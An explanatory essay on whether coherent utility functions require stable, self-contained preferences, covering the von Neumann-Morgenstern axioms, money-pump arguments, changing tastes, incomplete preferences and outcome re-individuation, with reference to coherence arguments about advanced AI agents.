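# Do coherent utility functions require stable, self-contained preferences?

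## What a utility function is, and what it means for preferences to be self-contained

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. Economists use utility functions to model buyers and investors, philosophers use them to work out what rational choice demands, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to design agents and to forecast how very capable agents would behave. Those forecasts often rely on a coherence argument. Roughly, an agent whose choices fit no utility function will accept a needless loss somewhere, and capable agents avoid needless losses, so capable agents will choose as if they were maximising some utility function. The agent in such arguments usually ranks outcomes the same way from one day to the next and from one setting to another, which people generally don't do. It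 isn't obvious which steps of the argument require this fixed ranking.

### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

The theory starts with preferences and derives utility from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent and compares one item with another. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B for the agent. Two other relations are defined from this one. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The agent is indifferent between A and B, written A ~ B, when both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold.

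Choices rarely come with guaranteed results, so the theory ranks lotteries as well as outcomes. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability; pA + (1−p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what a ranking of lotteries has to be like before numbers can represent it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a paper on whether a stream of numerical rewards can express every goal, give the conditions as four axioms:

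- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any A, B and C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p between 0 and 1, pA + (1−p)C ~ B.

Completeness allows an agent to like an apple and a banana equally, but not to lack a view about the pair. Some theorists reject this requirement. Transitivity rules out preferring the apple to the banana, the banana to chocolate, and chocolate to the apple. To illustrate independence, suppose two coins have the same chance of landing heads. One pays an apple on heads, the other pays a banana on heads, and both pay chocolate on tails. An agent who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin, whatever that chance is. Economists were sceptical of this axiom when the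 theory was new. Continuity requires that if an agent ranks the banana between the apple and chocolate, some weighting of a coin that pays the apple or chocolate makes flipping it exactly as good as getting the banana for certain.

The theorem is that a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function U with two properties. First, A ≽ B exactly when U(A) ≥ U(B). Second, the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, so that U(pA + (1−p)C) = pU(A) + (1−p)U(C).

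The break-even point also gives us a way to measure U. Suppose an agent prefers apple to banana and banana to chocolate. We can set U(apple) = 1 and U(chocolate) = 0, then find the chance of the apple at which the coin, which otherwise gives chocolate, is exactly as good as the banana. If that chance is 70 per cent, U(banana) = 0.7. If we had instead set U(apple) = 100 and U(chocolate) = 20, U(banana) would be 76, and this scale would describe the agent equally well. U is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that we can multiply every value by the same positive number and add any constant without changing the preferences it represents. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Only the ratios of differences are fixed. For example, the difference between banana and apple is 0.3 of the difference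 between chocolate and apple on both scales (0.3 out of 1 on the first, 24 out of 80 on the second).

In the modern theory, preferences come first and the theorist constructs U to fit them, so the numbers are not quantities of pleasure. Nineteenth-century economists, by contrast, held that people prefer X because it gives them more pleasure. The theorem also leaves open what a preference is. Many economists treat it as a summary of what an agent chooses, while many philosophers treat it as a mental state that causes the choice.

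### A basic money pump

None of this gives an agent a reason to satisfy the axioms. The best-known reason to satisfy transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with intransitive preferences finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it worse off than not trading.

Preferences can easily form a cycle even when each one is reasonable on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because of its red ball, box 2 to box 3 because of its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the two boxes' other balls equally attractive.

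Suppose a stamp collector's preferences form such a cycle. She prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and she will pay 10 cents to swap any stamp for one she prefers. She walks into a shop with A, and the dealer offers her C for A and 10 cents. He then offers B for C and 10 cents, and finally A for B and 10 cents. She accepts each offer, so she ends up with the stamp she came in with and is 30 cents poorer. Nothing in her preferences stops the dealer from repeating the trades, and after a second round she has lost 60 cents.

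The money pump requires more than cyclic preferences. She must be able to rank combinations of stamps and money, and each preferred swap must remain worth some positive payment to her, whatever she has already traded away. The second assumption implicitly requires stable preferences. She must prefer C to A as much after six trades as she did at the start, however many swaps the dealer has offered. If she tires of swapping or comes to resent him, the trades end.

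The money pump also applies only to transitivity, so the other axioms need separate arguments. The philosopher Donald Davidson defended transitivity without appealing to trades. He argued that nobody could measure length if "longer than" were not transitive, and he thought the same was true of "preferred to" and measuring preferences. On that view, a cyclic ranking is more a sign that the observer has misdescribed the agent's preferences than a costly mistake by the agent.

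### Stable and self-contained

Strohmaier and Messerli write in *Preference Change* (2023) that traditional decision theory assumes agents with stable preferences. Taken crudely, that is false of any agent who learns things, as an extension of their expected utility example shows. A student is deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying and getting in is worth 20 to her, applying and being rejected is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. If she thinks her chance of getting in is 40 per cent, applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she should apply. She then hears that competition is stiffer this year and lowers her estimate to 30 per cent. The expected utility of applying is now 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, so she should not apply. Her preference between applying and not applying has reversed, although the values she assigns to the three outcomes have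 not changed.

Strohmaier and Messerli call this derived preference change, because new information drives it. They distinguish it from fundamental change, in which the agent comes to want different things for their own sake. The stability that matters to coherence arguments is that of fundamental preferences, which can stay the same even if the agent changes its plans every hour.

In 2014 a commenter in an online discussion of human values suggested a further assumption, that the agent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory has "self-contained" preferences. Such preferences take facts about the environment as inputs, but the environment does not set or change them. The commenter's example was an agent that wants more money while it has less than $5,000 and is indifferent to money beyond that. Its behaviour depends on its circumstances, since it will work for $500 when it has $4,000 but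 not when it has $6,000. Yet one unchanging utility function fits both choices. If x is the agent's total wealth in dollars, U(x) could be the smaller of x and 5,000. The $500 then raises utility from 4,000 to 4,500 in the first case and leaves it at 5,000 in the second.

The commenter doubted that people are like this, and offered a single day as evidence. The commenter began the day still wanting, from the evening before, to spend life writing fiction. E-mails from a mailing list on educational games then made a career in that field seem more attractive, and a philosophical discussion later in the day replaced that goal too. The commenter seemed to have no settled preference about careers, and expected to be happy in any of them as long as the environment kept reinforcing it. In a second example, a student's choice of college determined whom he would come to love. The commenter concluded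 that if environment A gives a person one set of goals and environment B another, there may be no coherent utility function that compares life in A with life in B.

The uniqueness part of the theorem makes this worry precise. Let U(x; c) be a contextual utility function, one that scores outcome x differently in different contexts c. Let c₁ be the morning of fiction and c₂ the hour with the mailing list. In c₁, the career of writer scores 1 and that of game designer scores 0; in c₂, the scores are reversed. The scale in each context is arbitrary, so the two scores of 1 don't show that a writer in c₁ and a designer in c₂ are equally well off. Multiplying the c₂ scores by 10 and adding 5 preserves every preference within c₂, but the career of writer now scores 5 in c₂, where the person doesn't want it, and only 1 in c₁, where it is the favourite. Comparing across contexts requires a preference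 about contexts, such as preferring to be a writer who wants to write over being a designer who wants to design. The commenter saw no reason to expect these higher-order preferences to be any more stable than the rest.

Another person in the discussion objected that career wishes are merely instrumental and shift with the niche a person occupies, while the things people want for their own sake are simpler and more nearly universal. If so, the day's swings would be what Strohmaier and Messerli call derived change. That is plausible for some of them, though the commenter who described them did not report learning anything that would make a career in fiction a worse means to a goal they already had. Another participant accepted that people have utility functions and objected only that those functions do not stay constant over time.

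The most formal reply concerned what preferences are about. Its author argued that, for an agent that gains and loses things over time, the theory applies only if preferences range over entire histories of the world rather than momentary states, and if the options are plans for the rest of time rather than single acts. A utility function of this kind can be written U(h), where h is a history. Bowling and colleagues treat a history as a sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, where each o is an observation and each a is an action by the agent. A single U(h) can give the same high score to the history in which a person reads about games and then designs them and to the history in which the same person reads novels and then writes them. The reversal between c₁ and c₂ disappears because the context is now part of what the agent ranks.

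This answers the charge of inconsistency, but not the doubt about whether the person's preferences are self-contained. Bowling and colleagues stress that goals, as they define them, make no reference to the environment, which limits the histories that can happen but does not affect how they are ranked. U(h) is therefore self-contained too, though it ranks whole histories instead of careers. Anyone who doubted that the person had a ranking of careers independent of context can equally doubt that they have such a ranking of whole lives.

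### Three claims about the environment

"Preferences depend on the environment" can mean at least three things, and the discussion of 2014 ran them together.

1. Utility takes the environment as an input. The agent has one function U(x), and x includes whatever facts about the surroundings the agent cares about.
2. The environment changes the utility function. The agent has U(x; c₁) in one context and U(x; c₂) in another, and a move from c₁ to c₂ replaces one function with the other.
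3. No ranking exists apart from an environment. U(x; c) ranks outcomes within each context, but no U(x) stands behind the family, and no ranking compares an outcome in c₁ with an outcome in c₂.

For the agent that stops wanting money at $5,000, the environment is an input to the utility function. We can't distinguish this from a case in which the environment changes the function by algebra alone. If outcomes are gains instead of total wealth, the same agent appears to have one attitude to $500 when poor and another when rich, and its preferences can be written as U(x; c), where c is its bank balance. Conversely, any collection of functions U(x; c₁), U(x; c₂) and so on can be written as one function of two arguments.

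A fixed preference that takes context as an input differs from a preference that changes with context in how the agent treats its own future contexts. A forum post, *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, gives the example of someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends. Suppose this person shops on Friday for Saturday. If the day is merely an input to a fixed preference, they buy oranges. If the weekend changes the preference, and Friday's function governs Friday's purchases, they buy apples and regret it the next morning. The post proposes adding a preference about preferences, a wish to be able to follow different tastes at different times, which would lead the shopper to buy oranges again. It also tentatively suggests that much real human inconsistency lies in such higher-order wishes.

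The evidence often doesn't show whether a preference has changed or a constant preference has responded to a new input. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, reports that rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste but begin to want it when short of salt, even before they have tasted it in that condition. That could be a constant preference for bodily balance with salt level as an input, or a new taste. Sotala defines a preference in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as a function from the state of the agent and the state of the world to a decision. This definition is broad enough to fit any change in values, since a person whose values have changed is in a different state. Sotala considers this a weakness because the function doesn't explain how values change or how they might change next.

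The evidence is weaker for the strongest claim, that no ranking exists apart from an environment. The blog post *Rank-Linear Utility* reports a study in the journal *Management Science* in which researchers varied the range of sums, probabilities and delays in the choices they gave people. The utility curves they inferred changed shape with the range. People behaved as if the value of an amount depended on its rank among amounts they had recently met, so that $10 was worth more alongside $2, $5, $8 and $15, where it comes second, than alongside $2, $15, $19 and $25, where it comes fourth. The researchers found "no stable mapping" from amounts to subjective values and wanted to abandon stable functions altogether. A reader of the post objected that the experiments were short enough for subjects to remember every figure, which would make the effect a temporary bias on top of ordinary utility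 maximisation. The objection seems fair within limits. The data favour U(x; c) over a single U(x) for small choices in a laboratory, but an experiment on amounts of money cannot show that people have no way of ranking one context against another.

The three claims also differ in whether they conflict with the axioms. An environment that serves as an input causes no difficulty, because the axioms place no limit on what an outcome may contain. The absence of any ranking across contexts conflicts with completeness, but only if the options include contexts as well as the outcomes within them. A change of utility function violates no axiom, because each axiom constrains a single preference relation and none links it to another that the same agent holds later or elsewhere. The fruit buyer could satisfy all four axioms on Friday and again on Saturday with the ranking reversed, and by von Neumann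 and Morgenstern's theorem would have a utility function for each day. A dealer who traded with the buyer on both days could still exploit the reversal.

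## What happens to money-pump arguments when preferences shift

The axioms constrain only one preference ranking at a time. To show that violating an axiom leads to a loss over several trades, a money-pump argument therefore needs a premise about how the agent's choices at different times are connected.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) relies on two such premises. The book aims to show that rationality requires each of the four axioms by describing trades that would exploit anyone who violated it, though for continuity the trades only come close to exploitation. The first premise is that the agent's preferences don't change during the trades. The second is what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has passed up. An agent whose tastes shift violates the first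 premise, and one that takes its own past into account when choosing violates the second.

### Tea and coffee

Suppose an agent wakes up every day with a voucher for one cup of tea that night. In the morning, having coffee that night is worth $3 more to it than having tea, but by evening it values tea at $3 more than coffee. Every morning a dealer offers to swap the tea voucher for a coffee voucher for $1, and every evening he offers to swap it back for another $1. The agent accepts both offers, so it ends the day with the voucher it started with and $2 less. After 30 days it has lost $60 and gained nothing.

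Now suppose there is no voucher, and a café serves the agent tea every morning and coffee every evening, charging $1 to serve the other drink. The agent pays $1 for coffee in the morning and $1 for tea in the evening, and drinks each when it is served. It has made the same payments as before, but each drink was worth $3 more to it than the one it replaced, so the agent is $4 better off.

None of the rankings breaks an axiom in either case. But the voucher holder's morning and evening rankings disagree about the same cup, while the café customer's rankings are about two different cups. The voucher holder lacks dynamic consistency, the property that a plan judged best now is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out. We can show this by scoring each way the voucher holder's day could go, counting $3 for the preferred drink and subtracting whatever the voucher holder has paid.

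| How the day goes | Score by the morning ranking | Score by the evening ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tea voucher, pay nothing | 0 | 3 |
| Swap for coffee and keep it, pay $1 | 2 | −1 |
| Swap both times and end with tea, pay $2 | −2 | 1 |

In the morning, the best plan is to swap for coffee and keep it. By evening the agent can only choose between the last two rows, and it now prefers to swap back. That result is below doing nothing all day in both the morning and evening rankings, so the agent has done badly by either standard.

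### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The economist Robert Strotz wrote in 1955 about planners who will not want to follow their own plans. Later work, including Peter Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) and a 1990 book by Edward McClennen, distinguishes several ways for such a planner to choose.

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and takes its first step, without asking whether it will follow through. The naive voucher holder swaps for coffee in the morning, intending to keep it, then swaps back in the evening, and so loses $2 a day.

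A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and treats those predictions as fixed. It works backwards from the last choice, a method called backward induction. The sophisticated voucher holder foresees that it would swap the coffee voucher back, so its options in the morning are free tea and tea for $2. It keeps the tea voucher and loses no money.

A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out even if it would later prefer not to. The resolute voucher holder swaps for coffee in the morning, refuses the evening offer, and drinks the coffee, even though by then it would rather pay $1 to exchange it. At the café, all three kinds of chooser act the same way because the agent never wants to depart from its plan.

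Foresight removes the $2 loss, but the agent no longer gets the result it wanted most in the morning. By its morning ranking, coffee for $1 scores 2 and free tea scores 0, so the sophisticated agent would pay up to another $2 for a coffee voucher that it could not exchange.

Foresight also doesn't protect the agent from every dealer. Suppose the agent starts the day with a coffee voucher and knows that the dealer will offer tea for $1 in the evening. It predicts that it will accept, an outcome worth −1 by its morning ranking. The dealer then offers to stay away that evening in return for $1 now. If the agent pays, it ends up with coffee for $1, which scores 2, so the sophisticated agent pays. It has spent $1 to keep a voucher it could have kept for nothing by refusing both offers, which is a loss by both rankings.

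This trick has the same structure as a pump that Gustafsson uses against agents with fixed, cyclic preferences. In the standard pump, a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can avoid exploitation by foreseeing the later trades, taking C, and stopping. In Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, the collector holds A, and the dealer first asks for a small payment to leave her alone. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses that too, he offers C for A. She would accept C at the last step because she prefers it to A. She can foresee this, so she would take B at the step before, because she prefers B to C. She therefore pays at the start, because she prefers A minus the payment to B. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty also tries to rebut the objection that a cyclic agent could foresee the exploitation, using dominance reasoning on a modified set of trades.

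Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational. He assumes that rational preferences can't force anyone to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation, however unlikely. If we applied that assumption to preferences at different times, every foreseeable change of taste that a dealer could exploit would be irrational. That is hard to accept, and he doesn't claim it, since his agents' preferences never change. The voucher holder has a reason to want its tastes to settle down, but no agreed taste to settle on, since a permanent taste for either coffee or tea would stop the dealer from exploiting it.

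Resoluteness would defeat the dealer too, because the resolute agent with a coffee voucher plans to refuse both offers and does so. Gustafsson considers six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. If the agent acts against its preference at the moment of choice, he thinks it acts irrationally, because its preferences already reflect everything it cares about. If adopting a plan changes its preferences, the agent has escaped by giving up the preferences that made it exploitable, which he counts as a success for the money-pump argument. If adopting a plan makes it impossible to deviate, the agent has used an option that the original problem didn't contain. In another version, the agent values keeping to its plan, which makes the plan part of the outcome.

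His first objection looks at least as strong when tastes have changed. By evening, the voucher holder no longer wants coffee, which was its only reason for the plan. But this is an objection to calling resoluteness rational, so someone who wants to predict how a machine will behave can set it aside. An engineer could build an agent that carries out its morning plans, and that agent would not lose the $2.

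### What the theorems establish

The debate about AI has mostly concerned a different departure from the axioms. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that theorems prove the first step of the coherence argument, which is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorem exists.

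He argues mainly by checking the theorems that people cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and related ones by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, connect axioms with utility functions and do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that a policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

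Money-pump arguments link the axioms to losses, but their conclusions are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions such as separability. Thornley also points out that these arguments are usually used to show what rationality requires, while the argument about AI depends on the prediction that advanced systems will satisfy the axioms.

He seems right about the theorems. *On Money Pumps*, which formally defines invulnerability to such trades, supports this by showing that behaviour can be invulnerable and take every opportunity for gain while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. Two further conditions are needed to get back to an agent with a single ordering of options. A coherence argument with better-stated premises is still possible, but completeness is the most doubtful premise. If completeness fails, the agent has no utility function of the usual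 kind, and Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also fail, because they all assume completeness.

An agent with incomplete preferences has what Thornley and Gustafsson call a preferential gap, meaning it prefers neither of two options but isn't indifferent between them. We can tell a gap from indifference by improving one option slightly. In Thornley's example, someone prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg, but if she has a gap, she may still prefer neither.

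Suppose she holds the egg. The dealer offers to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album back for the egg if she pays a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she accepts both, she ends up with the same egg and a dollar less. Her preferences don't require her to accept both, so whether she loses the dollar depends on how she chooses between options she doesn't rank.

### Keeping what one has

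One simple way to choose is to keep what you have. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom when it has pepperoni, and mushroom to pepperoni when it has mushroom. Wentworth treats this as one incomplete ranking combined with a habit of keeping the current pizza, although it looks at first like a ranking that changes with the pizza the agent holds. The agent likes either topping better than plain cheese, and likes both together best, but has no ranking of pepperoni against mushroom.

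Wentworth models the agent as a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Their scores, in that order, are (0, 0) for plain cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for a pizza with both. The committee accepts a trade only if neither score falls. It will move from plain cheese to anything else, and from either single topping to both, but it won't swap one topping for the other. Wentworth argues that some committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences, although it may need more members.

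The same model covers preferences that depend on the route the agent took. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route. The traveller can't move directly between them, so never has to rank them. His main real-world example is a financial market, whose response to prices depends on how past trades have distributed wealth among its participants. He thinks markets are hard to exploit but generally have no utility function.

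The pizza committee won't lose a dollar to the dealer with the egg and the album, since it would refuse the initial swap. But it can miss out on gains, and four years later Wentworth withdrew the claim that such an agent need not follow a dominated strategy. In the example in Wentworth and Lorell (2023), *Why Not Subagents?*, which replaces one of the toppings, the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom but doesn't rank anchovy against either. It holds mushroom, and a dealer offers to swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. The committee vetoes anchovy, so it never reaches pepperoni, which both members would have accepted in place of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the members would do better to agree in advance to accept certain trades with certain probabilities, and that such agreements complete the committee's preferences.

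Whether this counts against the committee depends on what a money pump is supposed to show. The committee has missed a gain, but no dealer has taken anything from it. Gustafsson does not treat missing a gain as a sign of irrationality, because an endless series of ever-better offers can make even an expected utility maximiser forgo one. People who forecast AI behaviour may care more about missed gains. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker J says that competition eliminates systems that others can drain of resources, but gives systems no similar reason to avoid path-dependent preferences. N replies that they do have a reason, because such preferences can lead them to pass up free gains, which N expects sufficiently powerful AI systems not to do.

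### Consulting the options already turned down

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the committee's trouble came from its veto rule, and that a better rule would leave the gaps in place. Under his Caprice Rule, an agent that can see a sequence of trades leading from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni will make the first trade. An agent that has turned down an option will also not later accept anything strictly worse than that option by its own preferences. So after giving up the egg for the album, the collector refuses to pay a dollar for the egg, because she could have kept it for nothing.

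This rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards. She gives up the egg only if she could next get at least one thing that is no worse than the egg, so she always has an option she may choose. The rule could make her act against her preferences only by making her reject an option for being worse than the egg and take something even worse. By transitivity, everything on offer would then be worse than the egg, and she would not have given up the egg.

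Gustafsson designed his Precaution Money Pump for people with gaps who use foresight but ignore what they have turned down. The collector holds the egg, and the dealer makes up to four offers, each only if she refuses the one before:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

Assume that a difference of a couple of dollars never makes her prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg. She might accept or refuse the last offer, so refusing the third could leave her with the album and a dollar less, which is worse than the free album, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the free album. If she is cautious, she takes the free album at the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg for $2 and the free album. She doesn't rank these, so she might pay the $2. Refusing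 the first offer risks paying $2 instead of $1, with no prospect of anything she prefers to the egg for $1, so she pays $1 to keep an egg she already owned.

If she keeps track of what she has turned down, the pump fails. She won't pay $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1 for it, and she won't pay $1 for the album after refusing it for free. She ends up with the egg or the album and pays nothing. Gustafsson accepts that a rational requirement to stick to one's plans would block this pump, but he denies that such a requirement exists. By the last offer, she can no longer get the album for free, and he thinks this loss is a sunk cost that gives her no reason to refuse the album for $1.

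That may be right about rationality, but it matters less for predicting what an agent will do. The rule makes the collector no worse off by her own ranking, so she can adopt it even if she isn't obliged to. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite this line of criticism when they argue that expected utility theory is unnecessary for rational agency, and that engineers can instead build tool-like systems whose preferences are only locally coherent.

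Wentworth raised the more practical objection that real agents don't know which trades they will be offered. He suspected that rules like Caprice rely on the artificial simplicity of small decision trees. Thornley answered that an agent can apply the rule to its best guesses. Suppose accepting anchovy gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of later being offered pepperoni, and it would accept that offer with probability p. Accepting anchovy is then a lottery with a 0.5p chance of pepperoni and a 1 − 0.5p chance of anchovy. If the agent has a preference between this lottery and mushroom, it chooses the one it prefers. If it has no preference, neither choice is dominated.

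He also questioned whether completing the preferences of a short-sighted agent would help. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. There is a 50 per cent chance that choosing B would have led to an improved A, and a 50 per cent chance that choosing A would have led to an improved B. The agent misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Always choosing the same option helps only if some opportunities are more likely than others. If the chances are 60 and 40 per cent respectively, always choosing B reduces the risk of missing an improvement to 0.4. Only foresight can eliminate that risk.

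*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalizes this kind of policy as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences, and picks any that was not strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under certainty, this holds for both naive and sophisticated choosers. Under uncertainty, the proof for naive choosers, but not the one for sophisticated choosers, requires that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The result follows easily for resolute choosers, because they stick to a plan that was acceptable at the start. The proofs cover finite decision trees of any size or complexity, which partly answers Wentworth's worry about small ones.

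The rule might also gradually lead the collector to act as if her preferences were complete, because each option she turns down restricts what she may choose later. Petersen argues that this can't happen when the agent knows the structure of its decision tree, since it chooses a whole plan at the start. When it doesn't know the structure, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much of the ranking it can fill in, and if no new options appear, it fills in nothing.

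In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth replied that this merely moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that a choice does not reveal a preference. An agent that picks B from a menu of A, an improved A, and B might pick the improved A if it faced the same menu again. A single run is consistent with both complete and incomplete preferences, and the difference would appear only across many runs. Anyone who wants to predict the agent's behaviour within one run therefore has reason to share Wentworth's concern.

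In all these proposals, the agent's history affects which options it may choose but not its preference ranking ≻. Let M be the menu of options now available, and let R(h) be the set of options the agent has turned down over history h. Thornley's policy allows the agent to choose x from M only if no option y in M or R(h) satisfies y ≻ x. Someone who has given up the free egg must therefore keep the album rather than buy the egg for $1, while someone offered the same menu without that history may choose either. A contextual utility function U(x; h), by contrast, would let the ranking itself change with history.

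Suppose the voucher holder swaps for coffee in the morning, turning down free tea. By evening, it can choose only coffee for $1 or tea for $2, and it now prefers free tea to both, so the rule forbids both options. Thornley's guarantee that something permissible always remains fails here because the voucher holder preferred coffee for $1 to free tea in the morning but has the opposite preference by evening. Petersen likewise includes stable preferences among the conditions used in the proofs.

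## Putting the context into the description of the outcome

One fixed ranking can fit the café customer in the tea-and-coffee example, because a morning coffee and an evening coffee are different outcomes. When an agent's choices seem to depend on context, decision theorists often describe the outcomes more finely in this way, so that one option ranked inconsistently becomes two options ranked consistently. Some sensible people then no longer count as inconsistent. But if outcomes can be split without limit, any behaviour counts as consistent, and the claim that an agent maximises a utility function predicts nothing about what it will do.

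### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines a dinner guest who would like an apple. If the fruit basket holds only one, she takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If it holds two, she takes one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking a particular apple, and z taking the other. She chooses x from the menu {x, y} and y from the menu {x, y, z}.

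These choices violate contraction consistency, also called property α. If an agent chooses an option from a menu, it must still be willing to choose that option after some of the others are removed. Anyone who always picks the top option in a fixed ranking satisfies this condition, because removing lower options can't change which one is on top. The guest violates it because she takes y when z is on the menu and refuses y when z is removed. Her choice from the smaller menu requires x ≻ y, while her choice from the larger one requires y ≽ x.

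The standard fix is to split y into two options. Let y₁ be taking the last apple and y₂ be taking an apple and leaving one behind. Her ranking is y₂ ≻ x ≻ y₁, and we can represent it with U(y₂) = 1, U(x) = 0 and U(y₁) = −1. The one-apple menu is now {x, y₁}. It doesn't contain y₂, the option she takes when there are two apples, so property α no longer applies to the two choices.

Some cases of this kind don't need the repair. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a restaurant customer who orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frogs' legs. A natural explanation is that the customer infers from the frogs' legs that the kitchen can probably cook a steak. The customer wants the same things from a meal as before but has learned something about the steak, whereas the guest has learned nothing new about the apple.

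Sen argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. He therefore doesn't conclude that the guest is irrational. Putting the context into the outcome doesn't avoid this difficulty, because we chose the description "taking the last apple" knowing about her manners. Her choices alone fit other descriptions equally well. She might take apples only from baskets that hold an even number, which would also explain why she refuses a single apple and takes one of two, but would mean that she refuses one of three. To predict what she will do with three apples, we need to know why she refused the last one.

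We could avoid choosing between these explanations by putting the entire menu into the description of every option. But then no option would ever appear on two menus, so nobody could violate property α.

### Broome's limit

The philosopher John Broome proposes limiting the repair by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple deprives the other guests, which is a reason to care whether an apple is the last one. But nobody can defend a strange pattern of choices by pointing out that the basket holds an even number of apples, because that gives no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

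Broome's own example is a man called Maurice. Mountains frighten Maurice, so he prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering. Sightseeing bores him, so he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. But he would feel like a coward if he turned down mountaineering to stay at home, so he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle, which can be removed by splitting staying at home into two outcomes. If H₁ is staying at home when he could have gone to Rome and H₂ is staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, his ranking is H₁ ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H₂. By Broome's rule, Maurice can defend his preferences this way only if it is rational for him to prefer H₁ to H₂.

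No choice could show whether Maurice prefers H₁ to H₂, because H₁ is available only when the alternative is Rome and H₂ only when the alternative is mountaineering. Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) calls preferences of this kind impractical and warns that splitting outcomes finely enough threatens to make the axioms trivial. Dreier's solution is to ask people whether they had the finer distinction in mind. If Maurice says he had never thought of the two evenings at home as different, his preferences are cyclic after all.

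Broome uses this argument against the view, usually traced to David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and only combinations of preferences can be. He argues that the rules about combinations exclude nothing unless some individual preferences count as irrational. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies that the Humean view survives. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a decision already captures everything relevant to the agent, so it provides no way to judge whether that description is legitimate. Another response is to accept exceptions to transitivity instead of splitting the outcomes.

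Broome's limit doesn't help much with forecasting, whichever side is right about Hume. It concerns what an agent could reasonably care about, but a machine might care about something unreasonable, such as whether the number of apples is even. To predict its choices, we need to know which differences it responds to, reasonable or not.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has used the most extreme version of the repair to argue that coherence arguments don't imply goal-directed behaviour. Let a policy π be a rule that picks an action after every possible sequence of observations and actions, and let h be a complete history. We can define:

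U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would take at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π always produces a history that scores 1, the maximum, so no other policy can do better in any environment. A policy that departs from π with probability q has an expected utility of 1 − q. This construction works for any π, so every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function.

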